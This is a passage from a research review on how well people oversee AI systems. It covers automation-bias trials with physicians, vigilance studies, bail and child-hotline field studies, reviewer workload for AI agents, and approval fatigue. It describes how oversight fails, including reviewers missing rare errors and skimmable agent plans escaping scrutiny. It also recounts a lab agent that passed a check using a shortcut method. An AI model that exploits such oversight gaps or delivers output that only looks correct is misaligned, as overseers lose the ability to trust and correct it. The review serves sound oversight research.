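In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how AI language models work and how to evaluate their output (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got the model's normal advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors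 in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with normal advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time with normal advice and 76.1 percent with planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was about twice as large, or 29 points.

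Zwaan and colleagues objected that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Everyone in the comparison group had good advice, so the trial cannot show how the physicians would have done with no advice, or with the same errors from a human colleague. A physician with a misprinted textbook would also do worse than one with a correct copy. To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment has to show that people accepted a machine's answer when other information they had showed it was wrong.

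The objection is sound, and it affects the choice of remedy. If physicians follow any plausible advice, whatever its source, warning them about machines will not help much. But the result for a patient is the same, because trained physicians who were free to ignore the advice still repeated some of its errors in their diagnoses.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below its baseline. The Greek trial is better suited to testing whether the same advice from a person would do as much harm. In that trial, wrong advice labelled as human also did a good deal of harm.

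Bad advice can have a very large effect on experts. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

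| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the correction rate. Zwaan's objection applies here too, because these figures also compare good advice with bad, and some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been difficult without any advice. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, so knowledge gave some protection.

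### What happens when people learn that the AI was wrong

People might catch more of an AI's errors if they could learn its weaknesses by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people can learn these weaknesses, but only if someone tells them the right answers.

Participants first answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded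 how often participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, they did not. The final question in both was one that the participant had felt unsure about. The third experiment assigned people to feedback or no feedback at random, and its final question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Here the advisor was therefore always trying to talk people out of a right answer. The table shows how often it succeeded in the final conversation:

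| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: unsure participants | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: confident participants | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: confident participants | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. Trust was high from the first conversation and mostly fell when people saw mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good advisor.

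Feedback showing that an AI is usually right also seems to make people more likely to accept its errors. In the third experiment, people who had seen the advisor proved right four times gave up a confident, correct answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for people who had received no feedback. Trusting a reliable source is reasonable, but it is a problem for someone whose job is to catch the source's rare mistakes.

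A fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human advisors 65 percent of the time. They did not know in advance which kind they had, though 94 percent of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. Human advisors succeeded 65 percent of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33 percent when they argued for a false one. The AI succeeded 78 percent of the time with true answers and 63 percent with false ones. Its messages were about four times as long, and it may have been better at making a false answer sound plausible. If so, the problem is partly the quality of its arguments and not a special respect for machines.

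These advisors were unusually dangerous because the researchers had told them to persuade people by any argument, including false ones. The participants also knew little about the questions, whereas a benefits referee knows the law. But overseers often get worse feedback than these participants did. They may never learn whether an official decision was right, or may learn only long after approving the next hundred cases.

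### Long watches and rare errors

Some overseers watch a system for hours while it works correctly. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, originally because of radar operators and others who kept watch. People gradually detect less as they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement*.

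In the best-known task, which Norman Mackworth devised, a person watches a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reports the rare occasions when it jumps two steps. Mackworth found that performance was clearly worse after the first half hour. A half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

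Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory distinguishes two possibilities with the help of a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real faults the person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal events they wrongly report as faults. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a person watching a factory robot at first reports 84 percent of real faults and wrongly reports 16 percent of normal movements. Then d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later, the person reports only 69 percent of the faults.

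If false alarms have also fallen, to 7 percent, d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2. The person can still tell faults from normal movements as well as before, but wants stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If false alarms are still at 16 percent, d′ has dropped to 1.5 and the person has become worse at telling them apart. Experiments have found both patterns. Klein and Feltmate add another explanation, that people stop paying attention to the display for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports no faults and raises no false alarms, so the data can look like a mixture of the other two patterns.

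The remedy depends on the cause. An employer could encourage an overcautious watcher to raise more alarms by making clear that a false alarm does little harm. That would do nothing for a person who isn't paying attention and needs a break or a different job.

Rare targets are harder to detect even when people don't have to keep watch for long. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, people looked at rows of six disks and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. A larger disk appeared in 2 to 36 percent of the rows. People reported a smaller share of these disks when they appeared less often.

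An AI's errors become rarer as it improves, so better systems could be harder to check. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. They asked people recruited online to look for a T among similar L-shaped figures in 120 images. A simulated AI drew a box around a supposed T. The researchers varied its accuracy from 50 to 95 percent and told participants it could be wrong.

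Even a poor AI helped people on the images where it was right. But the more accurate it was, the less likely people were to notice its errors. At 95 percent accuracy there were only six errors to find. People also did much worse when the AI overlooked a T than when it drew a box around an L. They can check a wrong box quickly by looking at one figure, but to find a missed T they have to search the whole image. If the result carries over to Nevada's AI tool, a referee would notice a wrong citation more easily than a missing document.

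This weakens the case for letting a reviewer replace an accurate machine's answers. The break-even figure of 5.8 for a tool that is right 90 percent of the time is based on a constant correction rate, however rare the errors are. If that rate fell by half, an uncorrected error would have to do almost 12 times as much harm as a wrong override for review to break even, unless people also made fewer wrong overrides. They might, because someone who trusts a tool more will reject fewer of its right answers.

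People who only watch a reliable machine can also lose track of what it is doing, so when it fails they may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of eye movements during supervision, calls this the out-of-the-loop problem. The problem matters most for someone at a stop button. A referee reading one file at a time has a more active task and can take a break between files, though both have difficulty with rare errors.

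### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy is to make people reach their own conclusion before they can rely on the AI. Psychologists call measures that force people to think first "cognitive forcing". Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures, including a compulsory wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people liked the most effective versions least.

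A trial published in November 2026 had less encouraging results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

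The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in tests, then made it increasingly inaccurate. It was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so participants corrected 58 percent of its errors, not much better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Judging first did not help; in the last block, the group that judged first scored 52 percent and the other group 65 percent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

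The experiment also recorded what the group that judged first thought before they saw the AI's answer, which many experiments do not do. Their first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI failed, but in the last three blocks their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. They had often abandoned a correct judgement. This answers much of Zwaan's objection, since these participants had examined the evidence themselves before they saw the wrong advice.

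One possible reason is that, as the AI got worse, participants became less sure of their own answers before they lost trust in the AI. Repeated disagreement with a system that is supposedly 96 percent accurate could easily make a person doubt their own hearing. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

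One small trial cannot show that judging first never works. More than a third of the participants were still students, and the decline was faster and more complete than most real failures would be. Schlicker and colleagues also point out that independent judgement might help physicians keep their skills, even if it doesn't improve the immediate decision. An organisation that records the first answers can also compare them with the AI's and investigate any sudden increase in disagreements, which the individual physicians mostly failed to notice.

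### Explanations, warnings and planted errors

Explanations, which are meant to help reviewers spot bad reasoning, are perhaps the remedy designers have tried most often. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. The review of medical education that described the study of 223 professionals reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Explanations that make checking easier, such as a link to the exact paragraph of a statute, might therefore help, but fluent reasoning may only make a mistake more convincing.

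Warnings about particular cases have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of scores from three AI models of different families.

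Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. Zwaan's objection to the earlier trial does not apply here because both groups were shown the same errors, but the trial cannot show which part of the warning worked.

The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for other AI models to make them too. But Kim and colleagues found that when a model makes a mistake of its own, other models often make the same one. The light could then be green on some of the most dangerous cases, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might check those less carefully than before.

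Training is another common proposal, but the two ChatGPT trials provide little evidence on how much it helps. Every physician in them had completed AI training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trials show only that an AI's errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes testing overseers during their normal work by planting known errors in an AI's output. An organisation could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, have people regularly do the task without AI, and rotate them between tasks. Planted errors have the most support from the experiments. They give overseers prompt feedback, which reduced misplaced trust in the study by Jones and colleagues and slowed the decline in detection in Mackworth's. They also make errors more frequent. But they take up reviewers'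 time, and someone must make sure that none reaches a real claimant or patient.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Most participants in these experiments faced low stakes. A physician who misjudges a written case harms nobody, and the Greek teachers knew that no student would receive the grades they gave. People seem to check more when the stakes are higher. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users said they adjusted their checks to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much people miss when a decision matters. But the same people reported that under time pressure they cared more about finishing the task than about how the AI had produced its answer, and many real overseers are short of time.

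Laboratory tasks also remove information that could reveal an error. Participants in the heart-sound trial had no patient to examine and no other test results. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measuring trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fails to show when AI is useful to clinicians. These measures can also fail to show whether clinicians would catch the AI's errors in practice. A physician who can talk to the patient may learn a decisive fact that the AI lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues improved when they received more information about the patient.

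*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot with notes by physicians who did not. A computer classifier could not reliably tell the two apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This makes it unlikely that the physicians simply copied the AI, but it does not show whether they would have caught a serious error, because the researchers had not planted any.

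The evidence on whether experience helps people resist an AI's errors is inconsistent. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better in the mammogram study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast cancer diagnosis, also found that more advanced trainees were much less susceptible, but it tested only 20 trainees and used written descriptions instead of images. Experience made no clear difference among the Greek teachers or in the heart-sound trial. Experience probably helps most when it makes a person better at the particular judgement that the AI got wrong, and it may not help if it comes from approving the AI's answers.

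The experiments also contain far more errors than a useful system would:

| Experiment | Share of the AI's answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Greek teachers | 100% (one grade each) |
| Physicians with planted errors, both ChatGPT trials | 50% |
| Heart sounds | 10% at first, 100% at the end |
| Mammograms | None of the first 10, then 30% |
| Search for a T | 5% to 50%, depending on the group |

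Researchers need the AI to make many errors because a trial with one mistake in every hundred cases would take too long. But a high error rate may make people more alert, and the experiment in which people searched for a T suggests that they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Only the first block of the heart-sound trial matches Nevada's minimum of 90 percent. The AI was right 90 percent of the time in that block, and the people who had the final say over its answers were right 81 percent of the time.

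## Field studies of officials and workers who oversee AI systems

Field studies record what overseers do at work, where their decisions have real consequences. But researchers can rarely control when the AI system makes an error, so they have to use court records, or accidents such as a software fault, to work out whether an override improved the decision.

### Risk scores in Virginia courts

Virginia judges who sentence people for nonviolent felonies receive a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. A low score comes with a recommendation to keep the person out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but also systematically departed from its recommendations. They detected no gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. In an earlier version of the study,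 they reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Many of the departures involved young offenders. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so a judge who followed the scores would be harsher on the young. Judges often chose leniency instead, probably because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, according to The Washington Informer's account of the study. A judge may agree with the tool about the risk and still think prison is wrong for a 19-year-old. The study shows that human discretion weakened the tool's effect, but it doesn't show that the judges predicted badly. Following the scores strictly might not have achieved much either, since risk predictions explain only a tiny part of the variation in who reoffends.

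A recommendation can also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that the algorithm made judges less liable for a release that went wrong. If so, some judges who agree with an algorithm do so to protect themselves, without checking whether it is right.

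### Overriding a bail algorithm

Courts often override the risk tools they use, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when the overrides help. The most detailed evidence is in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended release or detention in each case. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

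The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested again. A departure from the algorithm is therefore harder to defend as a difference in values than it is in Virginia. But judges may still differ in how much risk they accept, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to avoid penalising judges just for being lenient. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the algorithm would have released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

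As in the New York bail study, nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimated it from differences between judges:

1. They took all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, they measured the share of this group released and the misconduct rate among those released. The court's rota assigned cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants.
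3. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. At that rate no outcomes would be missing, so the line gives the misconduct rate for the whole group.
4. They repeated this for other cutoffs, which showed how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violence, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When compared with a more sophisticated algorithm, 95 percent of judges did worse. A judge who did worse overall may still have made many good overrides, so these results don't mean that 90 percent of overrides were wrong.

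Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released, or about 13.2 people, committed misconduct. If they had released all 100, an estimated 14.7 would have committed misconduct. The 17 detained defendants would therefore have added only 1.5 cases, a rate of about 9 percent, so they were apparently safer than the people the judges released.

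That conclusion is fragile because the estimate of 14.7 has a standard error of one point. If the true figure were 15.7, the detained group's rate would be about 15 percent, nearly the same as the rate for those released. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance.

The result also depends on the algorithm. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, seems to be harsher than necessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues found this, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of a randomised trial, had also suggested it. Forcing judges to follow such a tool could make a court's decisions worse.

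### What set the better judges apart

About 10 percent of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain this. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise.

The estimates for individual judges were too rough to identify which ones were in the best 10 percent. Angelova and colleagues therefore called a judge "low-skill" if the probability of doing worse than the algorithm was at least 90 percent, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

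Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Experience, political affiliation, a law degree and work as a prosecutor did not clearly predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so this difference could be due to chance.

The groups also used the recorded facts in almost the same way. The researchers showed this by training a model to imitate each group's decisions from the information the algorithm had, much as Goldberg had done with his psychologists. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of themselves, as Goldberg's psychologists had, but high-skill judges did better than theirs. The models used only the recorded facts, so the high-skill judges must have benefited from other information, while the low-skill judges' use of it mostly added noise.

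These judges had little information beyond a written report. They usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The report contained details that the algorithm ignored. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a good predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors on file, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

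The high-skill judges set cash bail less often and more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If supervision itself prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will look better at predicting misconduct than they are. Some of the judges' measured skill may therefore come from choosing better conditions, which is still a valuable human contribution.

The study also provides unusually direct field evidence of occasion noise. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such an arrest is almost no evidence about the next, unrelated defendant, and a different judge had usually ordered the release. Yet the judge's release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants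 and less than one point for white defendants. There was no detectable fall in misconduct.

The drop came from low-skill judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 points. The rate for high-skill judges hardly changed, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two groups differed. This is limited evidence against the idea that human changeability improves oversight. The more useful reviewers seem to have been the steadier ones, and they added relevant knowledge.

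### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has helped them by using county records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. An investigation is the default at the highest scores, and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault as a natural experiment. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

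Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. If they had relied on the number alone, they would have treated two calls with a displayed score of 10 alike, even if one should have shown 17 and the other 4. Their decisions had also changed after the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply ignored it.

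The workers may have offset a faulty score without realising it was wrong, by giving enough weight to their own view of the family. The effect on the child is the same either way. But the study measured whether staff responded to the tool's errors, not whether their decisions were better overall than the tool's would have been. Staff could have corrected many faulty scores and still made other decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did.

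In a second study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues tested whether staff made the tool's effects fairer. They analysed four years of decisions and interviewed staff. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of Black children selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. When staff made the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the score left out.

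A smaller gap does not prove that decisions improved, because an office could also close the gap by investigating at random. The effect on accuracy was less clear and depended on the measure. The algorithm-only version is also hypothetical, because the county always left the decision to people.

Discretion can also widen a gap. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts how a risk tool meant to reform bail in Kentucky increased racial disparities because judges ignored its recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The same power to override can have different effects depending on who uses it and what they know.

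### Why field staff can catch errors that laboratory subjects miss

The hotline workers did better than many people in experiments, who often accept an AI's mistakes. The most likely reason is that the workers had other evidence. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's history. Participants in the heart-sound trial had only a recording. The bail judges were in between, with a report that contained a few facts the algorithm ignored, but only a minority of them used those facts well.

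How easily people notice an error also depends on its source. The software fault corrupted the tool's inputs but not the worker's own information, so the two were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Manchanda and colleagues cite faulty data as one of the main reasons to let people override an algorithm. Reviewers have a harder time noticing an error that comes from a misleading document they also read.

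The hotline office had screened calls for years before it adopted the tool, and its workers still gathered information on every call. By contrast, Nevada's referees will get a finished draft, which gives them less reason to work through the file first.

A less reliable tool may help by keeping people involved. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of differing quality. Those with the poorer AI learned to work with it better and improved, with most of the improvement coming from the more experienced recruiters. This fits the laboratory finding that people miss more errors when the machine is usually right.

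### How many reviewers an AI agent needs

A hotline worker handles one call at a time. An AI agent, which pursues a goal through a series of actions such as editing files or running programs, can act far faster than anyone can check. Suppose a group of agents takes 1,000 actions an hour, the organisation sends 10 percent of them for review, and each review takes two minutes:

reviewers needed = 1,000 × 0.10 × 2 / 60 ≈ 3.3

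This assumes that reviewers work every minute of the hour and that requests arrive evenly. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40 would take about 14 reviewers, before allowing for breaks, holidays or busy periods. A single reviewer per shift would have 36 seconds per action, or would have to leave 70 of the 100 requests waiting or unchecked.

More reviewers help little if the wrong actions reach them. Suppose 1 percent of the actions, or ten an hour, are harmful mistakes. A random 10 percent sample will include one of those ten on average. If reviewers catch 37 percent of the mistakes they see, about the rate of the unassisted committees in the study by Shi and colleagues, they will stop roughly one mistake in 27. A rule that sent half of all mistakes to review would let the same staff stop five times as many, but mistakes that the rule's author did not foresee may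 never reach a person.

Two minutes may also be far too short. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to check at a normal reading speed. If each of the 100 items sent for review had a log this long, the organisation would need 50 reviewers.

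### How often users approve and interrupt

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of these requests. People who get many requests in a row may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 95 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 95 percent of them all. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how many of the harmful requests they approved, which cannot be worked out from the overall rate.

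Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

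This could be a sensible use of limited attention. It could also mean that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, where more goes wrong, or that cautious people stopped using the product. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations or show how many harmful actions happened before anyone interrupted.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, which found that experienced developers often assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

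### Right answers by the wrong method

Passi and Singh saw such a failure in a computational biology laboratory during fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies.

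The agent produced a tidy file with numbers inside the permitted range, and the scientists at first counted the task as a success. When they examined the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A reviewer who checked only the result would have approved the method, even though it could have given a badly wrong answer with a different set of flies.

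Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. One programming language used in the laboratory numbers video frames from zero, and another numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks this difference can shift every label by one frame, yet the program runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible.

The lead researcher had a way to check for larger faults. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the two lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds and needs no log, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It would also miss a shift of one frame, because the lines would still alternate.

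The team could have prevented some failures by specifying the method in advance. Its members disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. Detailed instructions leave less room for bad shortcuts, but the scientist then has to do much of the thinking that the agent was supposed to do. The test also no longer shows whether the agent could have found an acceptable method itself.

These cases show how an expert can find an error that a check of the output would miss, but not how often experts succeed. The laboratory's purpose was to evaluate agents, so its scientists had time after each run to reconstruct what had happened. A scientist using an agent to finish a paper before a deadline might have accepted the tidy file without investigating further.

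### Who caught the errors in the X-ray experiments

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (November 2026), Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues counted who caught which problems during three sessions at an American X-ray facility, with more than 50 hours of active work. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that mapped how tiny particles were arranged in a thin film. A coordinating agent passed tasks to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose the next place to measure and drew the results.

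The researchers kept every message. Afterwards, an AI model searched the record for corrections and identified who had introduced each error and who had first caught it. It found 392 corrections over the three sessions. In 36 of them, no message showed where the error began. The rest divide as follows:

| Who introduced the error | Errors | Caught by the one who made it | Caught by another agent | Caught by the scientist |
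|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | 190 | 88 | 75 | 27 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 80 | 26 |
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 19 | – |

The scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 errors, or 16 percent, and the agents caught the rest. The agents also caught nearly all of the scientist's own errors, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

The agents mostly found faults by reading code and logs, while the scientist often found them by checking whether the results made physical sense. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the coordinating agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist saw on the map that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. The setting was correct but had no effect, and a specialist agent then repaired the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements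 had drifted towards the wrong type of structure.

The agents caught 155 of one another's errors, even though they all ran on the same AI model and might have been expected to share blind spots. In the second session, for example, specialists often corrected what the coordinating agent had said about their own programs. Copies of one model can evidently review each other usefully when they have different information, though this does not protect them against a mistake that the model makes in every role.

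The study counts only errors that somebody corrected and omits those that both the scientist and the agents missed, so the 16 percent is not a correction rate. Agents might also have caught some of the errors that the scientist caught if they had been given a few more minutes. The results come from one scientist at one facility, and an AI model did the labelling. A human checker confirmed 62 to 86 percent of the sampled chains of events, depending on the sample. The broad division of work is more reliable than any single number in the table.

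Human attention was scarce here too. The scientist wrote about 17 percent of the messages but less than 1 percent of the text. One specialist agent asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. Each such request took time the scientist could have spent looking at the map.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

The scientist at the X-ray facility could recognise an implausible map because of earlier experience with such measurements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi (2026), argues that using agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the basic problem an irony of automation. Operators lose the routine work that kept them in practice, but must still handle the rare failures, which are the hardest part.

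Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, which then get even less scrutiny.

This position paper argues from other people's research and reports no new measurements, so the strength of its claim depends on those studies. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* and the study of developers, so the three works are not independent.

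The closest evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced specialists at work in four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to point out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. This drop is large enough to matter to patients.

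But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The study supports the claim that people get worse at a task after getting used to help with it. It did not test whether the doctors also became worse at noticing the tool's mistakes.

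Other studies the paper cites are less directly about oversight. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity among those who used ChatGPT. This may only be because they were doing less of the writing. Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether AI use lowered the scores or whether weaker critical thinkers use AI more.

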